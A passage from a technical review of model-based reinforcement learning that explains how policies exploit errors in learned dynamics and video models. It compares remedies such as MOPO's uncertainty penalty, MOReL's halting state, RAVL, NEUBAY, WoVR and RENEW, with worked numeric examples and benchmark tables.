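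More experience corrects an overrated leap but not necessarily this kind of error, because the data already contain the correct rewards and the model fails to learn them at each refit. Shorter rollouts can't help either, since a single step can produce a wrong reward.

Disagreement between networks is also a poor warning, because they share the same loss and badly scaled targets and so tend to make the same mistake. MACURA's measure, as Barkley and Fridovich-Keil define it, compares only the predicted next states, so it would miss a disagreement about the reward even if one occurred. M2AC's uncertainty penalty further lowers rewards that are already too low.

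Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested both methods on humanoid-stand with one-step rollouts. With the original model, neither did better than a random policy. Both learned once the model had the two repairs, even with their data-filtering rules unchanged. The main fault was therefore in the model, not in how the methods filtered its predictions.

The experiment leaves open whether another filter could have worked, because it covered only one task and the researchers didn't tune either method extensively. M2AC kept half of the transitions in every batch, however bad they were. MACURA used a scaling factor of 5, so it rejected a transition only if the disagreement exceeded five times the average 95th percentile. In one-step rollouts, that would remove only extreme cases. A much stricter threshold could have discarded nearly all the synthetic data, which might have limited the damage but would have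 removed the benefit of the model.

Underestimation doesn't explain every failure. On the quadruped tasks, *Stealing That Free Lunch* found that the critic overestimated returns more with synthetic data than without it. Exploitation may have contributed, but frequent updates can also make a critic overestimate returns, even without a model. Comparing predicted and real rewards for the same actions would help separate these explanations.

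### Other methods that learn from a model

Synthetic data don't harm every method on these tasks. DreamerV3 learns a compressed representation of the environment and trains its policy on imagined trajectories in it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports its scores on 18 DMC tasks after 500,000 steps. Out of a possible 1,000, it scored 576 on hopper-stand and 113 on hopper-hop. The best of four model-free methods, which didn't include SAC, scored 762 and 80. DreamerV3 clearly learns on the two tasks that the repaired MBPO can't master, though it isn't far ahead of model-free methods. The 18 tasks don't include the humanoid or the quadruped.

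DreamerV3 has performed worse in independent tests than its reputation suggests. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) ran it on 28 DMC tasks and five Gym tasks with ten seeds each. They found it comparatively weak outside Atari games. They used the settings recommended for DMC throughout, which may have put DreamerV3 at a disadvantage in Gym.

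*MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a little synthetic data can help on hard DMC tasks. The method replaces 5% of the real transitions in each batch with one-step model predictions, each starting from a recorded state and using the current policy's action. The model works in a learned representation, and its training also penalises errors that would change the critic's estimate of the next state's value.

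The problem was in the critic. SAC and similar methods update the critic using the value of the current policy's next action, even if the agent has never taken that action in that state. Meanwhile, the policy moves towards actions that the critic rates highly, so it tends to find the critic's overestimates. On a task with a simulated dog, the critic's error was larger for the current policy's actions than for held-out recorded actions, and its overestimation grew with the number of updates per step.

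Adding the 5% of synthetic data removed the early overestimation. As updates became more frequent, performance on the dog tasks improved or held steady with these data, but stagnated or fell without them. With ten seeds per task, the method matched or beat strong existing methods on the humanoid and dog tasks. A model can thus reduce one form of exploitation, in which the policy takes advantage of the critic's errors, as long as the model's own errors are smaller.

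The benefit of synthetic data depended on both the model's quality and the choice of actions. It fell steadily as Voelcker and colleagues shrank the model's networks. When they generated the same amount of synthetic data with random actions instead of the policy's own, performance fell almost to the level of training without synthetic data.

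## Learning from a fixed dataset

All the methods so far let the agent act in the real environment while it learns. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of transitions collected earlier by other policies. This suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where plenty of data exists but trying out an untrained policy would be dangerous. However, the agent can no longer correct its model by acting in the real environment, which is the main protection against model exploitation.

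### Errors that no new data can correct

If a robot's model overestimates the chance of making the leap, offline training doesn't provide the failed attempts that would correct it. The model keeps predicting a 0.2 chance of success throughout training. The robot first attempts the leap after deployment, so the designer can't catch the problem beforehand by plotting model return against real return.

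Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, fitted a model to a million recorded steps from a partly trained policy controlling simulated robots, then trained a new policy on the model without any safeguard against exploiting its errors. At first, the new policy often did as well as the best model-free offline methods. After a few hundred updates, its real return dropped quickly on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and they attribute the drop to over-exploitation of the model. An offline agent trained this way would have to stop at the right moment without seeing its real returns.

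Many model-free offline methods keep the policy close to the one that collected the data. This is safe but rules out behaviour that the data don't contain. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue that a learned model should let the policy go further beyond the data. They took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run and changed the rewards to reward jumping. The best recorded episode had a return of 1,809 under the new rewards. Using only the recordings, MBPO reached 2,971 and MOPO, which adds a safeguard, reached 4,017. In a second task, an ant had to run at an angle of 30 degrees to its recorded direction. Only MOPO beat the best recorded return of 2,312, reaching 2,531 while MBPO reached 14.

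### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

MOPO trains its policy much as MBPO does, but lowers the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets how much reward each unit of error costs.

In the leap example, the model predicts an average reward of 2 for the leap and 1 for the safe route. A successful leap is worth 10 points more than a failed one, so λ = 10 converts an error in probability into points. If u is 0.2 for the leap and 0 for the safe route, the penalised reward is 2 − 10 × 0.2 = 0 for the leap and 1 for the safe route, so the robot takes the safe route. If u is only 0.05 for the leap, its penalised reward is 1.5 and the robot still leaps.

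MOPO's guarantee starts from an exact expression for the gap between a policy's model return, η̂[π], and its real return, η[π]. If real transitions replace the model's predictions one step at a time, each replacement changes the return by the difference in real value between the predicted and the true next state. The gap η̂[π] − η[π] is therefore γ times the expected discounted sum of these differences along the model's rollouts. Because the sum is over model rollouts, the agent can bound it without acting in the environment if it has a bound on each difference.

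If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1−γ). Each difference is then at most u/(1−γ), provided that u is at least the total variation distance between the true and predicted next states. With λ = γ/(1−γ), the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return of every policy. Let U(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along the model rollouts of policy π. If π̂ is the policy with the highest penalised return, then for every policy π

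η[π̂] ≥ η[π] − 2λ U(π)

The factor of 2 appears because the model can underestimate the return of π by up to λU(π), and the penalty then subtracts λU(π) again. The bound implies that MOPO can match any policy that stays where the model is accurate. In particular, it should do about as well as the policy that collected the data.

With γ = 0.99, λ is 99. If u is 0.001 at every step of a good policy, U is 0.1 and MOPO may score up to 19.8 points worse than that policy, out of 100. If u is 0.01, the limit is 198, which exceeds the 100 points available, so the guarantee is vacuous. Yu and colleagues also derive a smaller penalty for smooth value functions, but acknowledge that a designer generally can't verify smoothness offline.

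The guarantee has three conditions. The estimate u must be at least as large as the true error for every state and action. Training must find the best policy in the penalised model. The agent must also know the reward function, or u must cover errors in the reward as well. (*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the original theories of both MOPO and MOReL assume a known reward.)

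The first condition is the hardest to meet. MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. Suppose five networks predict torso heights from 0.7 to 1.7 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. In a more familiar but noisier state, they all predict about 1.2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.10. MOPO's penalty is five times larger in the second state, although the networks disagree by up to a metre in the first. Yu and colleagues therefore leave λ for the designer to tune, and advise a larger value if u underestimates the true error.

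### Sending uncertain actions to a dead end

Kidambi and colleagues' method, MOReL, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most α. A known pair keeps its reward and its predicted next state. An unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives −κ at every step. Kearns and Singh's E³ also merged unknown states into a single state, but used the result to decide when to explore.

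Suppose that rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, that κ = r_max, and that the model has the right starting states. Then the return in this pessimistic model exceeds a policy's real return by at most

2γ r_max α / (1−γ)²

With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and α = 0.0001, no policy can gain more than about 2 points from the model's errors, however long it trains. With α = 0.01, the limit rises to 198 points, almost the full range of possible returns, so the limit is useful only if "known" is defined very strictly.

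A second bound compares the learned policy with the best one. If training finds the best policy in the pessimistic model, its real return falls short of the optimum by at most

4γ r_max α / (1−γ)² + [ 2r_max / (1−γ) ] × E[γᵀ]

where T is the step at which the optimal policy would first take an unknown action in the real environment. With the same numbers, the first term is about 4. The second is about 1.3 if the optimal policy meets its first unknown action at step 500, but 73 if it does so at step 100. More data can shrink the first term, but the second remains if the data never cover what the best policy does.

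Kidambi and colleagues prove that every offline method suffers a loss of this kind in some environments, because the best policy there spends a small fraction of its time on state-action pairs absent from the data. They describe the upper and lower bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, but that comparison ignores constant factors. With γ = 0.99 and a fraction of 0.002, the upper bound on the loss is 40 points and the lower bound is about 1.1, so the result doesn't rule out a better method in practice.

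An agent can't guarantee a model's accuracy, so MOReL uses four networks and labels a state-action pair unknown when the largest distance between any two of their predictions exceeds a threshold. In the torso height example, this distance is a metre, so MOReL would detect the disagreement that MOPO's estimate misses. According to *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), MOReL's published code has no HALT state, and its penalty looks quite different from the one in the MOReL paper.

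Kidambi and colleagues plotted a policy's return in both the pessimistic model and the real environment throughout training, a comparison that is missing for MBPO. The two returns rose together, and the return in the model never substantially exceeded the real one. On the same data, training without pessimism produced the collapses described earlier. These results are good evidence that exploitation was a problem on these tasks and that MOReL prevented it.

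The two forms of pessimism differ most when a short unfamiliar stretch leads somewhere better. Suppose a familiar area gives a reward of 1 per step, and two unfamiliar steps with no reward lead to an area that gives 2 per step. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100. If MOPO subtracts 10 for each unfamiliar step, crossing is worth about 176, so its policy crosses. In MOReL, the first unfamiliar action leads to HALT, so crossing is worth −198 if κ = 2, and its policy stays. MOPO does better than MOReL if the crossing is safe, but worse if it contains a hazard such as a hole in the floor.

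Later methods still use absorbing states. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends uncertain rollouts in an absorbing state with a reward of 0, which is milder than a large negative reward. A reward of 0 is pessimistic only where the agent could otherwise expect positive rewards. If every other step has a reward of −1, the agent has an incentive to reach the absorbing state.

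### Benchmark scores, then and now

The usual benchmark, D4RL, contains recordings from the simulated hopper, half-cheetah and walker. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The "random" datasets come from an untrained policy and the "medium" ones from a partly trained policy. "Mixed" datasets contain everything an agent recorded while learning, and "medium-expert" datasets combine medium data with recordings from a fully trained policy.

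In 2020, MOPO scored higher than MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was hopper medium-expert, where MOPO scored 24 and MBPO 56, so the penalty could also hurt performance. Kidambi and colleagues reported an average of 64.4 for MOReL, 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for CQL, a model-free method that lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) reports a highest average of 83.6, for a pessimistic method called VIPO, and several other methods score about 80. The best model-free average listed is 76.0. MOPO scores 70.3, almost double its original score, so different implementations, tuning or versions of the data probably explain part of the apparent progress. The ideas behind MOPO and MOReL are still relevant, and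 *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats MOPO's penalty and MOReL's pessimistic model as parts that a designer can combine in one algorithm.

### Overestimation with a perfect model

If model errors are the whole problem, a perfect model should solve it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving everything else unchanged. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty becomes zero. Their comparison used MOBILE, a later relative of MOPO, and their own method, RAVL:

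| D4RL dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

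Perfect dynamics ruined MOBILE on most of the hopper and walker datasets, though half-cheetah suffered much less.

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short rollouts that these methods take from MBPO. In a corridor of numbered squares, for example, suppose the agent moves at most one square per step, the recordings cover squares 0 to 5, and every rollout lasts three steps. The agent can reach square 6 after one step and square 7 after two, so some rollouts continue from those squares and the critic learns what happens there. It can reach square 8 only on the third step, when the rollout ends. Square 8 is therefore an edge-of-reach state, which a rollout can reach on its last step but never earlier, whatever the policy.

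The critic uses the value of square 8 to compute its target for square 7, but never computes a target for square 8 itself. Suppose the critic's network gives square 8 a value of 50, although its true value is zero. With γ = 0.99 and no rewards on the way, the value of square 7 becomes 49.5 and that of square 5 about 48.5. The policy then steers the agent toward square 8. Since one network computes all the values, raising the estimate for square 7 can also raise the one for square 8, which raises the next target again. An online agent would eventually reach square 8 and find no reward there, but offline the starting states never change, so the critic never gets the data that would correct its error.

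A small experiment supports this explanation. The agent was a point moving on a plane, and its training rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the task's full 30. Even with the true dynamics, the critic's values grew without limit, and the final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards. When Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states only, which were 0.4% of the states visited in training, the policy learned the task.

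The evidence is less direct for D4RL with a learned model. The critic's estimates exploded, but the rewards in the model's rollouts stayed below 10 and didn't exceed the true rewards. They would have had to be around 100 million to produce such estimates. Inflated model rewards therefore didn't cause the explosion, but a smaller amount of exploitation could have gone unnoticed.

RAVL moves the pessimism from the model to the critic. It trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

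Q_n(s, a) ← r + γ × min over i of Q_i(s′, π(s′))

If four critics value square 8 at 50, 20, 5 and −10, the target for square 7 uses the minimum, −10. In states with training data, the critics agree, so taking the minimum changes the target little. RAVL kept its high scores when it used the true dynamics. With learned models, it averaged about 77 on the 12 datasets, compared with 80 for MOBILE.

Sims and colleagues argue that uncertainty penalties work largely by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie, and the researchers found that existing penalties correlate with disagreement among RAVL's critics. As models improve, the penalties shrink and the edge-of-reach problem they masked returns.

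Their result is consistent with MOPO's theorem, which assumes that training finds the best policy in the model. Short rollouts break that assumption when they end in states where the critic is untrained. Exploitation may still matter offline. Sims and colleagues note that models for the main benchmarks are unusually accurate and that harder tasks may also need a penalty for model error. MOReL is a partial exception, because Kidambi and colleagues claim it doesn't need such short rollouts. Rollouts as long as the task would not be cut off early, so it is hard to attribute the collapses they saw without pessimism to an untrained critic.

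### Optimising for the average model

Longer rollouts would make the edge matter less but give the model's errors more time to grow. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) also describes this dilemma. Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), uses long rollouts and drops the penalty for uncertainty.

A fixed dataset is compatible with many different environments. Pessimistic methods optimise the policy for something close to the worst of them. A Bayesian method weights each possible environment by its probability given the data and maximises the average return. Its policy has a memory of the current episode, so it can infer which environment it is in and adapt after deployment without further training.

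Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays 1 point half of the time. Suppose the second also pays 1 point, with a payout rate equally likely to be 90% or 10%, and the agent has 100 plays. It could try the second machine five times, which is almost always enough to tell the two cases apart, and then use the better machine. It would earn about 90 points in the good case and 48 in the bad one, or 69 on average. Playing only the first machine earns 50. An agent that prepares for the worst case compares 48 with 50 and never tries the second machine.

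In larger tasks, the critic overestimates values again when the penalty is dropped. Long rollouts reduce this error because, as in value expansion, the critic's estimate after H steps is multiplied by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 points at the end of a rollout adds 53 points to the starting value if the rollout is 64 steps long, and less than 1 point if it is 512. This helps only if the predicted rewards along the way are reasonably accurate.

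NEUBAY stops a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold set from the recorded data. It calculates the standard deviation of the networks' mean predictions for every recorded state and action, and sets the threshold at the quantile ζ of those values. With ζ = 0.99, 1% of the recorded pairs exceed the threshold. If steps were independent and resembled the data, rollouts would last about 100 steps on average, or about 10 with ζ = 0.9. Ni and colleagues use ζ = 1, which sets the threshold at the largest disagreement in the data, so a single odd recording could make it too lenient. Unlike MACURA, NEUBAY has no other limit on rollout length except the end of the episode.

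Each rollout uses one of 100 networks from start to finish, since each network represents one possible environment. Kurutach and colleagues had found that this allows some overfitting, and a policy with memory could in principle identify the network and exploit its errors. Using 100 networks makes such exploitation harder. Layer normalisation inside the model keeps long predictions from diverging. Without it, predicted states in one half-cheetah experiment diverged rapidly after about 10 steps.

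In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the longest quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Lowering ζ shortened the rollouts and reduced the average D4RL score for the three simulated robots:

| Quantile ζ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80.1 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 |

A lower threshold also changes which synthetic transitions the policy learns from, so the scores alone don't isolate the effect of length. But in the failed runs the critic's estimates were far above the policies' actual returns, as expected from the argument about overestimation.

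### Where pessimism is worth its cost

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It had the highest mean score on seven, with a statistically significant lead on three of those. Its average was below that of the best pessimistic method on each of the four groups of tasks. The gap was small on the D4RL robots (80.1 against 83.6) and large in mazes an ant has to navigate (28.8 against 64.9).

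Its success depended on the data:

| Type of data | Number of datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

When the data are low quality, a policy can gain a lot from actions that the recorded policies rarely took. But the networks have little basis for predicting what those actions do if the data are narrow, so the average of their predictions may be a poor guide. On hopper medium, NEUBAY scored 54, while the best pessimistic method scored 111. Adding an uncertainty penalty raised NEUBAY's score to 106, but adding one in the mazes made its results much worse. The best size of the penalty also differed from task to task. Averaged over the D4RL robots, a small penalty made almost no difference and a large one reduced the score from 80 to 57.

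Giving the policy the memory that the Bayesian argument calls for had mixed effects. With a policy that sees only the current state, the average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL, a similar benchmark. On these robots, long rollouts mattered much more than adapting after deployment.

Theory favours pessimism by some criteria but not others. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for one-step choices between a finite number of actions, pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules are all minimax optimal, meaning that no rule has a substantially smaller loss in the worst case. Pessimism has an advantage under a criterion that accounts for how hard it is to predict the best action's value in each problem. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) proves that pessimism is minimax optimal for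 one-step decisions that depend on the situation, among problems grouped by how well the data cover the best policy. So pessimism is easiest to defend when the data contain good behaviour and the aim is to find it reliably.

The defender of pessimism can also reply that experiments do little harm in the slot machine example. Trying the worse machine five times loses 2 points, but one failed leap may destroy the robot, which then can't use what it learned. Ni and colleagues accept this and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical. But they reply that pessimism also discourages rarely recorded actions that might earn high rewards. When learning offline, a robot that underrates the leap never finds out that it was wrong.

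Some methods avoid uncertainty penalties but restrain the policy in another way. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give more weight to networks whose predictions are consistent with the critic's values, and penalise departures from a reference policy. They call the approach free of pessimism, but the penalty still discourages unfamiliar actions, including those whose outcomes the model predicts accurately. If the critic overestimates a state, the weighting may also favour networks that make the same mistake.

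All these comparisons depend on settings that are hard to choose offline. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the true environment, which they describe as common practice. Someone with only the recordings should therefore not expect to match the published scores, which show what the methods can achieve with good settings. Ni and colleagues suggest testing candidate policies in the learned ensemble instead. This would require no trials in the true environment, but a policy that exploits an error shared by all the networks would pass the test.

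## Correcting the model or the plan once errors appear

An error that all the networks share can pass every check on recorded data and show up only when the robot acts. If the robot tries the leap it planned using its model and falls, the designer can refit the model with the fall included, or ask people to pick out the model's unrealistic predictions. The designer can also keep the model and have the robot plan again at every step.

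### Refitting on the policy's own failures

Adding the policy's real experience to the data and refitting the model closes the Dyna loop. Ibarz and colleagues call this data aggregation and list it among their tools against exploitation. It suits the problem because a policy that exploits the model leads the robot to the places where the model is wrong, so the new data comes from there.

Refitting corrects overestimates that the policy acts on, but not underestimates of actions that it never tries. It can also create underestimates through bad luck. Suppose the model's 0.2 chance of success for the leap comes from one success in five similar jumps. Six failed leaps would lower the estimate to 1/11, low enough for the policy to return to the safe route. If the leap really succeeds half the time, there is a 1 in 64 chance that the first six all fail, after which the robot never tries the better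 option again. A neural network's estimate wouldn't follow these exact fractions, but failures should lower it too.

An experiment in *Dream-MPC* shows that a critic, like a dynamics model, can underestimate untried actions. A TD-MPC2 agent was trained to make a simulated dog run, with only its policy choosing actions, and its value estimates for its own behaviour were fairly accurate. But when its critic was applied to episodes from a much stronger policy, it gave them all nearly the same value and greatly underestimated the good ones. The underestimates were much smaller when TD-MPC2 was trained with a planner that also tried many random action sequences. The likely explanation is that the first agent had never seen the actions that earn high rewards. As with an underrated leap, comparing predicted and real returns on the agent's own episodes would not have revealed the problem.

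### What new data cost on a robot

In most of the robot learning experiments that Ibarz and colleagues reviewed in 2020, one person closely watched one robot, reset the scene, stopped unsafe motions and restarted the robot after failures. A policy that exploits its model fails often, so it needs more of this supervision than a good policy does. Robots can collect data unattended, but usually only in restricted set-ups, such as a bin with tilted edges that keep objects from falling out.

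The robot also changes while it collects data. Ibarz and colleagues found that wear on a gripper's fingers lowered a grasping policy's performance by 5% after as few as 800 grasps. In extreme cases, a walking policy stopped working within weeks. Old transitions then no longer match the robot's behavior, and a model that fits old and new data equally well may be wrong about the current robot. Ibarz and colleagues mention adapting the model to a short window of recent experience as one remedy.

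### Policies trained in video-prediction models

Several robotics projects in 2026 have used models that predict video of what will happen next, given recent camera frames and a sequence of actions. The policy is usually a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

These video models tend to be optimistic, probably because their training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two of them with a real robot on three tasks, such as putting a banana in a box. It tested three policies, each with five real and eleven simulated attempts per task, and both models made the tasks look easier than they were.

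*DreamTrue* (2026) measured the optimism more precisely, though against a conventional simulator instead of a real robot. The baseline video model's predicted success rate was roughly 0.919 times the true rate plus 0.087. A policy with a true success rate of 10% would thus have a predicted rate of 18%, while one with a true rate of 90% would have a predicted rate of 91%. The model overestimated weak policies most because it often showed failed grasps as completed. The paper's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

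A video model can still rank policies fairly well. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose model learned from a robot's undirected play, reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates. But these three comparisons tested existing policies, so they measured errors that a policy could exploit without training one to exploit them.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, refitted a video model on a policy's own attempts, including its failures. They worked with a real robot arm on five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks and scooping peanuts. Each round went as follows:

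1. The policy made 50 real attempts at each kind of task.
2. The researchers refitted the video model on these attempts, together with its original training data.
3. The policy made 500 simulated attempts at each kind of task in the video model.
4. A second model, which judges videos, picked out the successful attempts.
5. The policy trained to imitate the successful attempts, both real and simulated.

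To check the video model, Guo and colleagues replayed recorded actions in it and compared the outcomes on 50 clips in which the robot handled an object:

| Data used to refit the video model | Real failures shown as successes | Real successes shown as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 11 of 20 | 2 of 30 |
| Expert demonstrations and the policy's attempts | 1 of 20 | 4 of 30 |

Trained on demonstrations alone, the model showed 39 successes in its videos, but 11 were false, and a policy that imitated those would have learned movements that fail. After the refit, only 1 of 27 was false. The model's success rate fell from 78% to 54%, compared with a real rate of 60%, so it now slightly underestimated success. It also missed two more real successes than before, which could easily be chance, but the refit clearly did not reduce these misses.

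After two rounds, which required 500 real attempts in total, the policy's real success rate had risen by 39.2 percentage points. Guo and colleagues attribute 11.6 points of that rise to the simulated attempts, which suggests that most of the gain came from the real ones. The policy had little opportunity to exploit the model because it only imitated successful versions of what it already did.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) optimises the policy more aggressively, using reinforcement learning inside the video model. It shows a case where the model predicts a successful grasp but the real robot misses the object. Rewarding such a prediction teaches the policy to repeat the miss. WoVR has two defences that resemble parts of MBPO. It starts some rollouts from recorded states near the critical moment of a task, especially states where the policy has failed, so errors have less time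 to accumulate. It also refits the video model on data from the improved policy, but only occasionally, so people don't have to supervise the robot throughout training.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, Jiang and colleagues gave every method 2,500 recorded attempts per group of tasks. WoVR used 1,500 from the original policy and 1,000 from the improved one. Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, it raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains in a video model but lacks these defences, reached 50.9%, and reinforcement learning without a video model reached 44.6%.

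They also tested WoVR on two real robot arms, with three tasks per arm and 30 attempts per task:

| Robot arm | Original policy | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| AgileX Piper | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

Each success rate comes from 90 attempts, so the difference between WoVR and WMPO is about 2.3 standard errors on the first arm and 1.6 on the second. The advantage is therefore likely but not certain, especially on the second arm. The two methods also use different video models, so the table doesn't show how much the refit or the starting states contributed. The main results show that the policies improved in reality, but they omit success rates inside the video model, so they don't show how much of the simulated success was false.

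*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) refits its video model on attempts by each updated policy, with emphasis on failures that nearly succeed. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead lowers the reward for parts of a video that look wrong, much as MOPO penalises uncertain predictions. *WoVR+* (2026) extends WoVR to several cameras and longer tasks.

A policy can also exploit the model that judges success, so even a perfect video model wouldn't make this kind of training safe. In one experiment, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on rewards from a general-purpose vision-language model acting as the judge. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task, because the judge often reported success too early. Guo and colleagues also found such a judge too inaccurate without further training. They trained it on labelled attempts from the first round and accepted a video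 as a success only if the judge was confident enough. They didn't train it again in the second round, so it could still have misjudged new behaviour.

### Asking people which prediction is realistic

People can often recognise an impossible event without knowing how to perform the task. *RENEW* uses such judgements to repair a model's dynamics without new experience from the environment.

The method shows a person two predicted transitions and asks which is more realistic. Suppose that in one prediction an agent walks around a wall and reaches its goal in seven steps, while in another it passes through the wall and arrives in three. The person should choose the first as more realistic, but if asked which agent did better, they might choose the second, which would reinforce the exploitation.

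The answers enter the training loss through the model's own probabilities. For a sequence of transitions σ, let ℓ(σ) be the sum of log p̂(s′ | s, a), where p̂ is the probability that the model gives to each next state. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers sequence A to sequence B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

If the person chooses A, the loss is −log P(A preferred to B). Training therefore makes the realistic sequence more likely relative to the other. The preference probability P follows the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers also use to learn reward functions from human preferences, but here the log-probability of the transitions replaces the reward.

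In the experiments each sequence was a single transition, so the formula reduces to p̂(A) / (p̂(A) + p̂(B)). Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the wall stopping the agent and 0.6 to the agent passing through. The predicted preference for the realistic outcome is 1/3, and the loss is 1.10. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.12. But probabilities of 0.08 and 0.01 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on their ratio. One answer therefore carries much less information than one real transition, which records what happened.

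The experiments confirm that preferences are an inefficient way to learn a model from scratch. In small grid puzzles, a model learned from about a million answers had an error comparable to that of one learned from 1,000 real transitions, though on one sliding-tile puzzle its error was far lower. If each answer took five seconds, a million would take almost 1,400 hours.

RENEW reduces the number by starting with a trained model and asking about states where an ensemble of three networks disagrees. It chooses the actions at random, retrains on the answers, and then measures the disagreement again. In one test, each network had first learned a maze from 500 transitions and then received 1,600 answers, which would take a little over two hours at the same speed. The table gives the percentage of transitions that the model predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs:

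| Maze size | Before repair | Questions about random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 answers about random states made the trained model worse, probably because they overwrote predictions that were already right. RENEW, which asks about uncertain states, improved the model. But on two small continuous control tasks, with two candidate predictions per question, random states gave lower errors than uncertain ones. The paper suggests that random questions already covered these tasks well and that disagreement is a noisier sign of error when states are continuous.

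In these experiments, a program answered in place of people. It chose whichever prediction was closer to the true next state, so the answers contained no human mistakes. The experiments measured prediction error and disagreement, but not the returns of policies trained on the repaired models. Fewer errors should leave less to exploit, but a policy can still go wrong by exploiting a single remaining error.

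Unlike refitting on the policy's own data, RENEW can correct an underestimate without the robot having to try the action, because it collects people's preferences about random actions. But both candidates people compare come from the model, so this works only if the model sometimes predicts the true outcome. People may also find the leap difficult to judge, because a successful leap can look realistic in a single prediction even if the robot's motors are too weak for it.

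### Planning again at every step

A robot that replans from its actual state can recover from some errors without any change to the model. Ibarz and colleagues recommend replanning for this reason, along with shorter horizons. But planning is also optimisation, and it can exploit a model that the policy had used safely.

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a planner to policies that MBPO had already trained. They wanted the policies to cope with changes in the environment, such as a heavier torso or different friction, without further training. At every real step, the planner does the following:

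1. It starts with actions from the trained policy and tries variations of them in the learned model.
2. After each prediction, it shifts the predicted state by a limited distance in the direction that most lowers the critic's value estimate. This prepares the plan for bad luck.
3. It ends a rollout when the predictions of any two networks differ by more than a threshold, as in MOReL.
4. It scores each action sequence by the predicted rewards and the critic's estimate for the last state, and refines the best sequences over seven rounds.
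5. It executes the first action and starts again.

To test the third step, Herremans and colleagues used Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm must move its tip to a target. They trained five policies and ran each for 20 episodes per setting. The planner made the policy more robust to changes in the arm when uncertain rollouts were cut short, but did worse than the MBPO policy alone when they were not.

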